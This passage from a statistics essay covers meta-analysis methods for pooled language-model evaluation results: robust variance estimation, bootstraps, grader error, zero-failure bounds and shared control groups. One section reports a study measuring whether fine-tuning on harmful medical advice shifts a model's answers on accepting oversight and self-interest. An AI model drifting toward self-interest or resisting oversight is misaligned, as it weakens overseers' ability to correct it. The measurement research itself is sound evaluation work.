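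A simple correction, CR1, multiplies the estimated variance by m/(m − p), where m is the number of clusters and p is the number of coefficients estimated. For a pooled mean, p is 1. In the five-paper example, this raises the standard error from 1.02 to 1.14 points. CR2 adjusts each cluster's residuals according to how strongly that cluster influences the fit. If the working model is correct, CR2 removes the bias in the variance estimate. In the example, it gives the same standard error as CR1 because all the papers have equal influence.

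A standard error estimated from five clusters is itself very uncertain, so correcting it is not enough. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) compares six estimators and recommends correcting both the residuals and the degrees of freedom. The five papers have four degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, from 0.8 to 7.2 points. Without either correction, it would run from 2.0 to 6.0.

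The number of clusters can be a poor guide to the degrees of freedom. If one of 20 studies has half the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, a pooled mean has only about 3.6 degrees of freedom. Fisher and Tipton consider the approximation valid above 4. Pustejovsky's *Meta-analysis with cluster-robust variance estimation* gives an example from research on preventing school dropout. A test comparing four types of evaluator has fewer than 17 degrees of freedom despite 152 independent studies, because one type has only a few results.

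The wild cluster bootstrap does not rely on a t-distribution. To test whether the average gain is zero, the analyst multiplies all the results in each cluster by +1 or −1, chosen at random for that cluster, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this many times. Using the same sign throughout a cluster preserves the correlations inside it. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the statistic is at least as extreme as the original one. *Cluster Wild Bootstrapping to Handle Dependent Effect Sizes in Meta-Analysis* (Joshi, Pustejovsky and Beretvas, 2021) reports simulations in which the bootstrap kept false positives under control and detected real effects more often than the small-sample corrections did. The advantage was greatest in tests of several coefficients at once.

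With very few clusters, the bootstrap can't produce a small p-value. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs, and two of them, all positive and all negative, give a statistic with the same absolute value as the original. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. In the five-paper example, the bootstrap p-value equals this minimum, while CR2 gives 0.025.

### RVE compared with three-level models

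A three-level model is the main alternative when the covariances are unknown. It gives every study a random effect and every result within the study another:

result = μ + study effect + within-study effect + estimation error.

The usual form of the model treats the estimation errors as independent, even within a study. If they are correlated, the study effect absorbs much of the shared error. Williams and colleagues found this in simulations, where high correlations made such models overestimate the variation between studies. The intervals for the pooled mean still had close to 95% coverage with 20 or 50 studies.

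Adding RVE to these three-level models brought no substantial improvement, but it did help simpler models that ignored the grouping. However, Williams and colleagues used the same correlation in all studies, so they did not test less regular correlation patterns, where RVE would have more to correct.

The methods differ more in meta-regression. López-López, Van den Noortgate and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing meta-regression methods for examining moderator relationships with dependent effect sizes*, tested slopes rather than pooled means, using simulated pools of 5 to 80 studies with an average of two, four or eight results each. For a characteristic that varied only between studies, ignoring the dependence produced false positives more than 20% of the time in most conditions, instead of the intended 5%. Three-level models also produced too many false positives when there were fewer than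 20 studies. RVE with a CR2-type correction stayed close to 5%.

The trade-off was that RVE gave wider intervals. It generally needed at least 40 studies for an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect, whereas a three-level model needed only ten when the characteristic varied within studies. López-López and colleagues also applied both methods to 870 results from 316 studies of programmes against antisocial behaviour, to examine whether effects were larger when the outcome measure closely matched the programme's content. The three-level model gave a p-value of 0.009, while RVE gave 0.134 and an interval more than twice as wide.

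CR2 is the safer choice for a small pool of independent studies. A three-level model is attractive when there are more studies and the analyst has some confidence in its assumptions. Neither method accounts for errors shared across studies if it groups results only by study.

### An error shared by different clusters

The central conditions in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, are that errors are independent across clusters and that the analyst knows which cluster each result belongs to. Errors within a cluster may follow any pattern. Pustejovsky and Tipton likewise assume that errors are independent across studies. Newer methods often keep the independence assumption. For example, *Meta-Analysis Without Normality* (2026) allows true effects to follow almost any smooth distribution, but its robust standard errors still rely on independent clusters.

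Suppose eight studies each report one score on the same benchmark. The choice of items causes an error S with a standard deviation of 3 points, which all eight studies share. Each study adds an independent error eⱼ with a standard deviation of 1 point. Then

result = μ + S + eⱼ,

pooled mean = μ + S + ē,

residual = eⱼ − ē,

where ē is the average of the eight independent errors. S shifts the pooled mean but cancels out of every residual. RVE therefore reports a standard error of about 1/√8 = 0.35 points, while the true value is √(3² + 1²/8) = 3.02. A 95% interval with the right degrees of freedom for eight independent clusters would extend about 0.8 points each way and contain the true value only about 21% of the time.

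No adjustment of the residuals can recover S, because eight scores close to 73% have the same residuals whether the true accuracy is 73% and the items are typical, or the true accuracy is 70% and the items are easy. CR2 and the wild bootstrap use the same residuals, so they cannot recover S either. With 80 studies instead of eight, the reported standard error would fall to 0.11 points, but the true one would still be 3.00.

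The missing information is in the products of residuals from different studies, which RVE leaves out because it assumes they average zero. Adding them all back would make the variance estimate zero for any dataset, because the weighted residuals of the whole pool always add up to zero.

In this example, RVE understates the standard error even more than the ordinary formula does. Each score has a total standard error of √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 points, which is what a model near 50% would have on 250 questions. Treating the scores as independent gives a pooled standard error of 3.16/√8 = 1.12 points, which is far too small but still three times the RVE value. A robust standard error well below the ordinary one can therefore be a sign of shared error, because the results agree more closely than results from independent samples of items would. Real differences between the studies could add enough scatter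 to mask this pattern.

Ecologists have a similar problem when the same species appears in several studies. Williams and colleagues used a model with effects for both study and species to reanalyse research on animal behaviour. The standard error of the pooled mean was 0.207. Adding robust standard errors clustered by study reduced it to 0.083, because they treated studies of the same species as independent. In their simulations of such data, 95% intervals contained the true mean about 90% of the time without robust standard errors and less often with them.

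Published meta-analyses of language models also assume that results from different studies are independent. Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs (2025), in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, pooled 195 accuracies from 20 studies that classified the sentiment of tweets, with 2 to 39 results per study. They used a three-level model that allowed for similarity within a study but not between studies. The pooled accuracy was 80%, with a 95% interval from 75% to 85%.

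Variation between studies accounted for about 71% of the total, variation within studies for 29%, and estimation error for almost none. The choice of individual tweets therefore matters little here, but a dataset's topic, difficulty and labelling errors could affect every study that used it. If the 20 studies had used only ten datasets, two studies per dataset, and differences between datasets had caused all the variation between studies, the interval would run from about 73% to 87%, even before allowing for the smaller number of clusters. An analyst would have to trace each study's dataset to find out whether anything like this happened.

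The number of articles can also overstate the number of independent clusters in a pool of exam results. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* combines 207 accuracies from 41 articles on biomedical questions. If several articles used questions from the same exam bank, there would be fewer than 41 independent clusters, and a correction for similarity within articles would not account for the overlap.

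### Regrouping the results

When a pool covers several benchmarks, the analyst can often choose better clusters. Suppose 12 papers each report one gain on each of the same six benchmarks, for a total of 72 results. Each result's error is the sum of three independent parts. Results on the same benchmark share a part with a standard deviation of 2 points, results in the same paper share a part with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each result has its own part with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of all 72 results has a true standard error of √(4/6 + 1/12 + 4/72) = 0.90 points.

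| Analysis | Groups available | Typical standard error reported |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all results as independent | 72 results | 0.34 |
| Cluster by paper | 12 | 0.37 |
| Cluster by benchmark | 6 | 0.85 |
| Merge all linked papers | 1 | None |
| Cluster in two directions | 12 and 6 | 0.86 |
| Crossed random effects | 12 and 6 | 0.90 |

*The true standard error is 0.90. The values for clustering include a simple correction for the number of clusters.*

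Clustering by paper is hardly better than ignoring the dependence, because the benchmark errors are the same in every paper and cancel when the analyst compares papers. Clustering by benchmark gives nearly the correct standard error, as it did for the nine results from three laboratories. But it leaves only five degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval must extend 2.57 standard errors each way.

Merging puts any two papers that share a benchmark, baseline run or other source of error into one cluster, and continues until no links remain between clusters. It is the safest of these remedies if the analyst finds every link. But it also joins papers that are linked only through other papers. If one paper uses MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a second uses GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench, and a third uses only SWE-bench, all three go into the same cluster. In a literature that relies on a few popular benchmarks,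 merging may leave a single cluster and no usable standard error.

Robust variance estimation (RVE) works better when sharing is limited. For example, 12 studies with private benchmarks could be added to the eight studies above, with each new score also having an item error of 3 points and an independent error of 1 point. Merging the original eight into one cluster leaves 13 clusters. A plain average of the 20 results has a true standard error of 1.33 points, but clustering by study would typically give an estimate of 0.66. If the analyst averages the eight linked results first and then weights all 13 clusters equally, the true standard error falls to 0.87, and RVE can estimate it with 12 degrees of freedom.

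Two-way clustering adds the variance from clustering by paper to the variance from clustering by benchmark, then subtracts the variance from treating each combination of paper and benchmark as its own cluster. Without the subtraction, each result's own squared residual would count twice. The smaller of the two cluster counts still limits the estimate's reliability, and this example has only six benchmarks.

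*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, runs a regression on individual answers to 116 survey questions, using up to 2,700 invented biographies, and clusters by both question and biography. The large effects of ideology survived this correction, but several small effects of race and age did not. The tools for meta-analysis are less developed. Williams and colleagues note that the established two-way method applies only to ordinary least squares. The clubSandwich package for R returns an error for models with crossed random effects. The metafor package calculates CR0 and CR1 for these models, but the analyst has to judge whether the results are valid.

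A model with crossed random effects accounts for both kinds of sharing directly, with one random effect for each paper and another for each benchmark. Unlike a model of individual questions, it needs only the published scores. *DEPART* (2026) uses crossed effects to study why language models perform unequally across languages. Its data cover seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, and its regression includes random effects for each pairing of model, benchmark and language. It omits an effect for all three together because each combination has only one result, so the effect could not be distinguished from noise.

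A statistical model can estimate the variance of an effect only from the groups in its data. Seven language models give little information about how much language models vary in general, however many languages each one answers in. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that all clustered methods become very unreliable with fewer than five independent models. It recommends treating such results as descriptive and not generalising beyond the models tested. The same caution makes sense for a pool with four benchmarks.

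Clustering by benchmark and crossed random effects both suit estimating an average over benchmarks in general. For the average over only these six, both methods give a standard error that is too large, because it includes real differences between the benchmarks. In that case, it would be better to calculate the item errors and put them into a covariance matrix.

That calculation is also the only option when every study uses the same benchmark, as in the eight-study example. Regrouping the studies cannot create a second sample of items, but the number of questions and a plausible item-level correlation are enough to estimate a rough covariance. With 250 questions, scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.9, the multivariate formula gives the correct standard error of 3.02 points. Even a correlation of 0.5 would give 2.37 points, almost seven times the RVE value.

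## Safety results: rare failures, shared graders and shared control groups

Many safety evaluations measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a dangerous request. A well-trained model may never fail during a test, and the results then can't be used to estimate how the errors are correlated. Another language model usually grades the responses, so its mistakes can affect every result in a pool. Other safety studies measure whether AI helps people with a task, and some compare several AI-assisted groups with a single unaided group.

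### What zero failures can show

If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance equals 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The exact bound is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

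Suppose a laboratory runs one model five times on the same 100 prompts and sees no failures. Treating the 500 responses as independent gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/500, or 0.6%. But if the model always fails or always succeeds on a given prompt, the four repeats add no information and the bound is 3/100, or 3%. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent.

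Most cases lie somewhere between. Let a small share s of prompts be risky, and let the model fail on those with probability q at each attempt and never fail on the others. The failure rate is then sq, and the chance that a random prompt produces at least one failure in five runs is s(1 − (1 − q)⁵). Zero failures on 100 prompts limits that chance to 2.95%, so

upper bound on the failure rate = 2.95% × q / (1 − (1 − q)⁵).

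| Chance of failure on a risky prompt (q) | Upper bound | Bound using the design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

*No failures in five runs of the same 100 prompts.*

Two runs on the same prompt have a correlation of about q here, so the last column divides 500 by the design effect, 1 + 4q, to get an effective number of trials. The resulting bound is slightly cautious. The analyst can't estimate q from a test with no failures, so 3% is the safe figure unless other data show how consistently the model fails.

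The same reasoning applies to five models that each answer the 100 prompts once. The bound on their average failure rate is 0.6% if they fail on unrelated prompts and 3% if they all fail on the same prompts.

The usual pooling methods fail with such data. Every estimated variance and covariance is zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero. A bootstrap resamples only zeros, and the residuals in robust variance estimation are all zero. Having a few failures barely helps. If two models each fail on 5 of 1,000 prompts, their estimated item-level correlation is about 0 if they share no failures, 0.20 if they share one and 0.40 if they share two.

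A common fix is to add half a failure and half a success to each result, but this can inflate the pooled failure rate. If ten laboratories each find no failures on 100 different prompts, every corrected rate is 0.5/101, so the pooled estimate is 0.5%, even though the upper bound from 1,000 independent prompts is only 0.3%. It's better to calculate the bound directly from the number of distinct prompts.

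### Reworded prompts

Testers often reword a prompt to get more trials. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how further training changes a model's tendencies, such as accepting human oversight or declining resources it doesn't need. He wrote 30 questions for each of these two tendencies, and a language model reworded each question six ways, giving 180 prompts per tendency. The six versions express the same idea, so the answers to them are correlated. He therefore bootstraps by resampling whole questions, keeping each question's six versions together.

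Suppose a model gave no unwanted answers to 180 prompts that are rewordings of 30 questions. The upper bound on its rate of unwanted answers would be 1.7% if the prompts were independent trials, but about 10% if the outcome depended only on the underlying question. If the correlation between versions of a question were 0.5, the 180 prompts would give about as much information as 51 independent ones, and unlimited rewordings of the same 30 questions would give only as much as 60.

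Kaplan also calculates the smallest change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. That threshold was about 3 percentage points for self-interest in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers. With reasoning switched off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, it was 6.5 to 11 points. For refusals of harmful requests, which he tested with 35 separate questions, it was 11 to 23 points. Refusals could therefore deteriorate substantially and the result could still be "no significant change". Kaplan's remedy is to report the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, so readers can see how large a change remains possible.

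To check the method, he compared two independent samples of answers from the same model. For self-interest, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. This confirms that the intervals account for randomness in the answers. The check doesn't cover uncertainty from the choice of questions, because both samples used the same ones.

A setting common to all the prompts can matter more than the number of prompts. Kaplan trained one version of Qwen on medical advice that was three-quarters subtly harmful, and another only on correct advice. The first version's rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 30 points lower with reasoning off, but with reasoning on the gap was 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from noise. An upper bound on the failure rate, calculated after zero failures, likewise applies only to the settings the laboratory tested.

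### What a grader's errors do to rates and contrasts

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe a grader by two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The observed failure rate is then

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

With a grader whose TPR is 90% and FPR is 2%, a model that really fails 1% of the time appears to fail 2.88% of the time, and one that really fails 2% appears to fail 3.76%. Both apparent rates are much too high, but the difference between them is 0.88 percentage points, close to the true difference of 1 point. The FPR at the start of the formula cancels in the subtraction, while the factor TPR − FPR remains and shrinks every difference by 12%.

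Taking a ratio does not remove the part of the grader's error that subtraction removes. The second model fails twice as often as the first, but the observed ratio is only 1.3. Analysts who pool ratios or log odds therefore keep that part of the error in their results.

The grader in Kaplan's study missed some harmful answers. On published medical answers of known quality, it labelled all the correct answers safe but only 77% of the harmful ones harmful. When the version of Llama trained entirely on harmful advice answered new medical questions, the grader labelled 53% of its answers harmful. If it missed the same share of harmful answers there, the true rate was about 69%. Missed failures also make a result of zero failures weaker evidence of safety. With this grader, no flagged responses on 100 independent prompts would give an upper bound of 3.8% on the failure rate instead of 3%.

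All this assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time, but one writes long warnings that the grader often mistakes for harmful content. If the false positive rate is 4% for that model and 2% for the other, their observed failure rates differ by about 2 points even though the models are equally safe. Subtracting one rate from the other doesn't remove this error, and neither does pooling many such comparisons from the same grader. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel when it rates one model before and after a change, provided the biases stay the same, though he notes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the grader's blind spots. Constant biases are more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from different companies.

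### Calibrating the grader

With some human labels, the analyst can estimate both rates and correct the observed one:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Feng and colleagues include the uncertainty in the two estimates when they test whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerance. Their variance terms also show how much error several results share if they all use the same human labels. For models A and B with true failure rates π_A and π_B, the covariance of the corrected rates is approximately

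[ π_A π_B × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − π_A)(1 − π_B) × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and acceptable responses that people labelled.

Suppose ten models each fail 1% of the time, and the grader above rates 5,000 responses from each, all to different prompts. People have labelled 50 harmful and 450 acceptable responses to calibrate the grader. Each corrected rate has a standard error of 0.79 percentage points, whereas the model's own responses alone would give 0.27. The errors in any two models' corrected rates have a correlation of 0.88. The average of the ten rates has a standard error of 0.75 points, while the formula for independent errors gives 0.25. The difference between two models has a standard error of 0.38 points, because the calibration error almost entirely cancels.

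The FPR matters especially when failures are rare. Among the 5,000 responses from one model, the grader would flag about 45 real failures and 99 acceptable responses. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which grading many responses this way gives a more powerful test than using the human labels alone. For a tolerance of 2% and a true failure rate of 1%, this grader doesn't meet the condition however many responses it rates, because its FPR would have to be below about 0.45%. A practical alternative is to have people check all 144 flagged responses, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed failures to estimate.

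Feng and colleagues tested their method on human-labelled comments and chatbot responses. It kept false certifications near the intended 5%, and a good grader made the method more likely to certify a model that was safe enough. They caution that their approximations may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the human-labelled set is very small, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for those cases.

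### Disagreement between graders

The choice of grader is another source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that also accounted for the choice of grader and prompt wording, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large.

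In the safety test, three language models graded 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of hazards such as self-harm and violent crime. Differences between the graders' average verdicts accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score. Their disagreements over particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording of the grading prompt added 12.4%. Of these three sources of variance, adding more responses reduces only the disagreements over particular responses. Another simulation was based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two responses is better. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from one grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage of the average over all graders and prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, they covered that average only 78% of the time, because the larger sample gave a narrower interval around one grader's opinion.

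These percentages are rough. With only three graders, the estimate of how much graders vary is imprecise, although the graders' total share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one Messing left out. The 141 responses also came from four models answering the same 36 prompts. Messing treats each response as a separate item, which may understate the error from the choice of prompts.

Kaplan's grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But he measured this by having the same grader score the same replies twice, which reveals inconsistency but misses any mistake the grader makes both times. He also studied contrasts, in which a grader's general leniency cancels, while Messing's percentages describe the error in an overall score. Neither study estimates how differently a grader treats different models, the component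 that matters most for a pool of contrasts, and Messing lists this omission as a limitation.

Using several graders helps less if they make the same mistakes, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. If graders' errors have a correlation of 0.44, then by the formula for the effective number of results, nine graders are equivalent to two independent ones, and three are equivalent to 1.6. Messing's projections treat graders as independent draws, dividing the variance between graders by the number of graders. A mistake that all the graders make doesn't cause them to disagree, so only human labels or another outside standard can reveal it.

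### One control group for several AI systems

An uplift trial measures how much AI helps people with a task. If several groups use different AI systems and one group works without them, that last group is a shared baseline. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Participants read descriptions of medical problems and chose a course of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Each group gave 600 responses, and 43.0% of all responses were correct. None of the AI groups differed significantly from the control group.

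The covariance between any two of the three contrasts is the variance of the control group's score. With 43% correct in each group, that is 0.43 × 0.57/600, or 4.1 squared percentage points. The variance of each contrast is twice as large.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Command R+ | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

*Approximate covariance matrix of the three contrasts with the control group, in squared percentage points.*

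The contrasts have a correlation of 0.5, and their average has a standard error of 2.33 points. Treating them as independent would give 1.65. An unusually good control group would lower all three contrasts, so the three non-significant results are not separate confirmations. Merging the AI groups solves the problem here, since they contain different people. Bean and colleagues did this for a second question, which asked participants to name relevant medical conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the merged AI groups (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

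The matrix doesn't account for responses that share a participant or a scenario. Most participants gave two responses, and if these had a correlation of 0.3, all the standard errors would be about 13% larger. The study also used only ten medical scenarios, which adds no error to results for those ten. But if the benefit of AI varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, in the same way for all three systems, the standard error of the average contrast would be about 3.9 points instead of 2.3 when generalizing to similar problems.

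Comparisons that share a control group are more strongly correlated when that group is small. In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six used only the internet, ten also had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. If individual results have the same variance σ² in each group, the differences between each Claude group's mean and the control group's mean have variances of σ²(1/6 + 1/10) and σ²(1/6 + 1/12), and a covariance of σ²/6. Their correlation is therefore 0.65, and the true standard error of their average is 28% larger than a formula that assumes independence would give.

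The study would have been more informative with the same 28 people if the control group had been larger. For k AI groups of equal size, the contrasts are most precise on average when the control group is √k times as large as each AI group. Here that means about 12 people in the control group and 8 in each AI group, which would lower the correlation between the contrasts to 0.4.

A control group can also appear in more than one document. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an average of 6.6 critical errors for the group using that model. The later Mythos Preview card gives the same figure, so it probably reused the earlier trial's groups. If so, an analyst who treated one contrast from each card as independent would count six control participants twice.

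### Tasks that almost nobody completes

Rare successes cause the same difficulty in human trials as rare failures do in model tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The organisers explain in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result.

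Individual steps had success rates nearer 50%, which made differences easier to detect, but Active Site notes that success on a step is a less direct measure of completing the whole job. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a cybersecurity trial with 157 participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills.

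Inverse-variance weighting works badly when one task is so hard that nobody succeeds. Suppose 40 people with AI and 40 without attempt two tasks. On the easy one, 24 succeed with AI and 16 without, a gain of 20 percentage points with a standard error of 11. On the hard one, nobody succeeds, and adding half a success and half a failure to each group gives a gain of zero with a standard error of 2.4 points. The hard task gets 95% of the weight, and the pooled gain is about 0.9 points. The hard task's estimate looks precise only because nobody could do the task, so the two results should be reported separately.

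## Checking a published pooled estimate: a 2026 meta-analysis of multi-agent systems

Most people who use a pooled result did not choose its studies, weights or correlations, but they can check much of it from the published tables. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 meta-analysis of multi-agent systems is a useful example. It tests its conclusion against many kinds of shared error but omits one.

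### The question and the studies

A group of agents that read each other's messages makes many more model calls than one model answering once, so a higher score may come from the communication or just from the extra computation. The meta-analysis therefore pools only comparisons in which the single model gets extra samples or the same budget as the group. In 360 of the 474 contrasts, the single model answers each question several times, and its most common answer is usually the one scored. In the other 114, both sides have the same budget. For example, Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives both sides the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that passing reasoning between agents can lose information but can't add any, so a single model that makes full use of its context should use an equal budget more efficiently.

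The pooled difference is −0.195 in log odds, with a 95% interval from −0.323 to −0.067. If a single model gets half the questions right, a multi-agent system would get about 45% right (42% to 48%). In the same analysis on the accuracy scale, multi-agent systems score 3.7 percentage points lower than single models (1.3 to 6.1).

These figures combine comparisons with repeated sampling, which test whether communication adds anything to a simple vote, and comparisons on an equal budget, which test whether it is a good use of computation. The repeated-sampling comparisons alone give −0.235 (−0.388 to −0.082). In the equal-budget comparisons, multi-agent systems were only 1.2 points behind on average. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi doesn't pool these separately because they come from just two studies. Most of the pooled estimate therefore concerns whether communication adds anything to a simple vote.

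The studies are not a random sample of the literature either. He chose five without a search protocol, to cover different ways of matching resources, then screened seven more papers against written criteria and accepted four. Six of the nine are sceptical audits of multi-agent systems. He kept one study out of the pool because it compared systems at roughly similar cost without matching the cost item by item. It was the only study where multi-agent systems came out ahead on average, by 2 points over two contrasts. He says the estimate describes this collection and not multi-agent research in general. A few missing papers could matter, since by his calculation adding two studies of typical size with a log odds difference of +0.125 would bring the upper end of the interval to zero.

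### Counting what the contrasts share

The 474 contrasts use only 149 baseline scores, about three contrasts per score. They come from eight studies, with 14 to 140 contrasts each, and cover 37 combinations of study and benchmark, with about 13 contrasts each. The largest study tests five multi-agent methods with four models on seven benchmarks, so it has 140 contrasts but only 28 baseline scores.

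Sajjadi Mohammadabadi fits a three-level model and calculates CR2 standard errors clustered by study. The confidence interval has 6.4 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of studies (eight) rather than the number of contrasts (474). He then repeats the analysis with different assumed correlations between estimation errors.

| Contrasts assumed to share error | Groups | Correlation | Pooled log odds | 95% interval |
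|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | −0.195 | −0.323 to −0.067 |
| Same baseline score | 149 | 0.5 | −0.191 | −0.325 to −0.057 |
| Same baseline score | 149 | 0.8 | −0.187 | −0.324 to −0.050 |
| Same study and benchmark | 37 | 0.5 | −0.197 | −0.344 to −0.049 |
| Same study and benchmark | 37 | 0.8 | −0.195 | −0.350 to −0.040 |
| Same study | 8 | 0.5 | −0.182 | −0.371 to +0.007 |
| Same study | 8 | 0.8 | −0.165 | −0.389 to +0.059 |

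The CR2 standard errors already allow for correlation within a study, so the assumed correlation mainly changes the weights, and the last two rows are not corrected versions of the first. The table therefore shows that the conclusion holds under most reasonable weights but not all.

A correlation of 0.5 between all the errors in a study is also hard to justify, because most benchmarks within a study share no questions. The rows for shared baselines are more realistic.

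### Why the assumed correlation hardly matters within baselines

The median contrast has an estimation variance of 0.012. Real differences between contrasts in the same study have a variance of 0.230, about 19 times as much. If the estimation errors of two contrasts have a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.012 = 0.0096. Each contrast has a total within-study variance of 0.012 + 0.230 = 0.242, so the overall correlation between the two is only 0.0096 / 0.242 = 0.04. For five contrasts that share a baseline, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.04 = 1.16, which makes the standard error of their average 8% larger than if they were uncorrelated.

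Correlation across a whole study has a larger effect because it applies to so many contrasts at once. If every contrast in the largest study had the median variance, the standard error of the study's average, ignoring real differences between studies, would be 0.042 with independent errors. It would rise to 0.044 with a correlation of 0.5 within each of the 28 baseline groups, to 0.050 with the same correlation within each of the seven benchmarks, and to 0.088 with that correlation across all 140 contrasts.

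The correlation between contrasts that share a baseline would matter much more in a pool with little heterogeneity. For example, the true effects of five versions of one prompting method might have a variance of only 0.003. With an estimation variance of 0.012 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average of the five contrasts would be 89% larger than under independence, instead of 8%.

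Small test sets have a similar effect. One study in the pool uses 20 tasks per comparison. For two systems near 50% with an item-level correlation of 0.5, the estimation variance is about 0.2, almost as large as the heterogeneity. The median of 0.012 is a poor guide to such contrasts, and the results of a pool made up of them would depend strongly on the assumed correlation.

The uncertainty also depends on which average is being estimated. If the target is the average over exactly these 474 contrasts, the real differences between them add no uncertainty. Only estimation error remains, and a correlation of 0.8 between the errors within a group of five roughly doubles the standard error. The assumed item-level correlation between system and baseline barely affects the published estimate, but it would matter for this target. For equally accurate systems, raising it from 0 to 0.9 divides the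 estimation variance of each contrast by ten.

The heterogeneity also makes the pooled average less useful to a developer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 95% prediction interval runs from −0.515 to +0.125 for the average of a new study, and from −1.411 to +1.021 for a single new contrast. By the second interval, a new multi-agent system could score from about 20% to 74% against a single model that scores 50%. Many multi-agent systems could therefore work well even with an average effect below zero.

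### Eight studies that agree

The meta-analysis also reports a wild bootstrap p-value of 2/256, or 0.0078. Eight clusters allow only 2⁸ = 256 patterns of signs, so this is the smallest value the test can produce, and much larger deficits in every study would have given the same result. The t-test based on CR2 gives a similar p-value of 0.009, but it also assumes that the eight studies are independent. Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression*, warn that even the best robust estimators can produce too many false positives when there are few studies.

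The bootstrap gives this result because all eight study averages are negative, but one of them is only slightly negative. In Tran and Kiela's study, multi-agent systems are behind by 0.7 points on average. Half of its 96 contrasts test a method in which one model refines its own answer step by step, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi himself classes that method as single-agent reasoning. Without those contrasts, the study covers only debate between agents, which is 0.2 points ahead.

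Another check concerns two studies that share authors. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that complex, automatically designed systems often amount to little more than repeated sampling with a vote. The other study introduces a multi-agent system that the first later tested. Fisher and Tipton note that reports from one laboratory may have related true effects, so it makes sense to treat the two studies as one cluster. The estimate then becomes −0.187, with an interval from −0.333 to −0.040. The bootstrap p-value becomes 2/128, or 0.016, again the minimum.

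Merging these two studies reduces precision only slightly because the other six still count as independent. The interval also stays below zero when any one study is left out. The estimates then range from −0.233 to −0.145, and dropping the largest study gives the one closest to zero. These checks are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single study, but they can't detect an error or a real effect that several studies share.

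Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also groups the contrasts by type of multi-agent system, which gives 19 clusters and an interval from −0.397 to −0.085. This puts contrasts for the same system from different studies into one cluster, but it treats contrasts for different systems in one study as independent, even when they share questions and a baseline. As he acknowledges, the larger number of clusters therefore doesn't mean there is more independent evidence.

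### Benchmarks that appear in several studies

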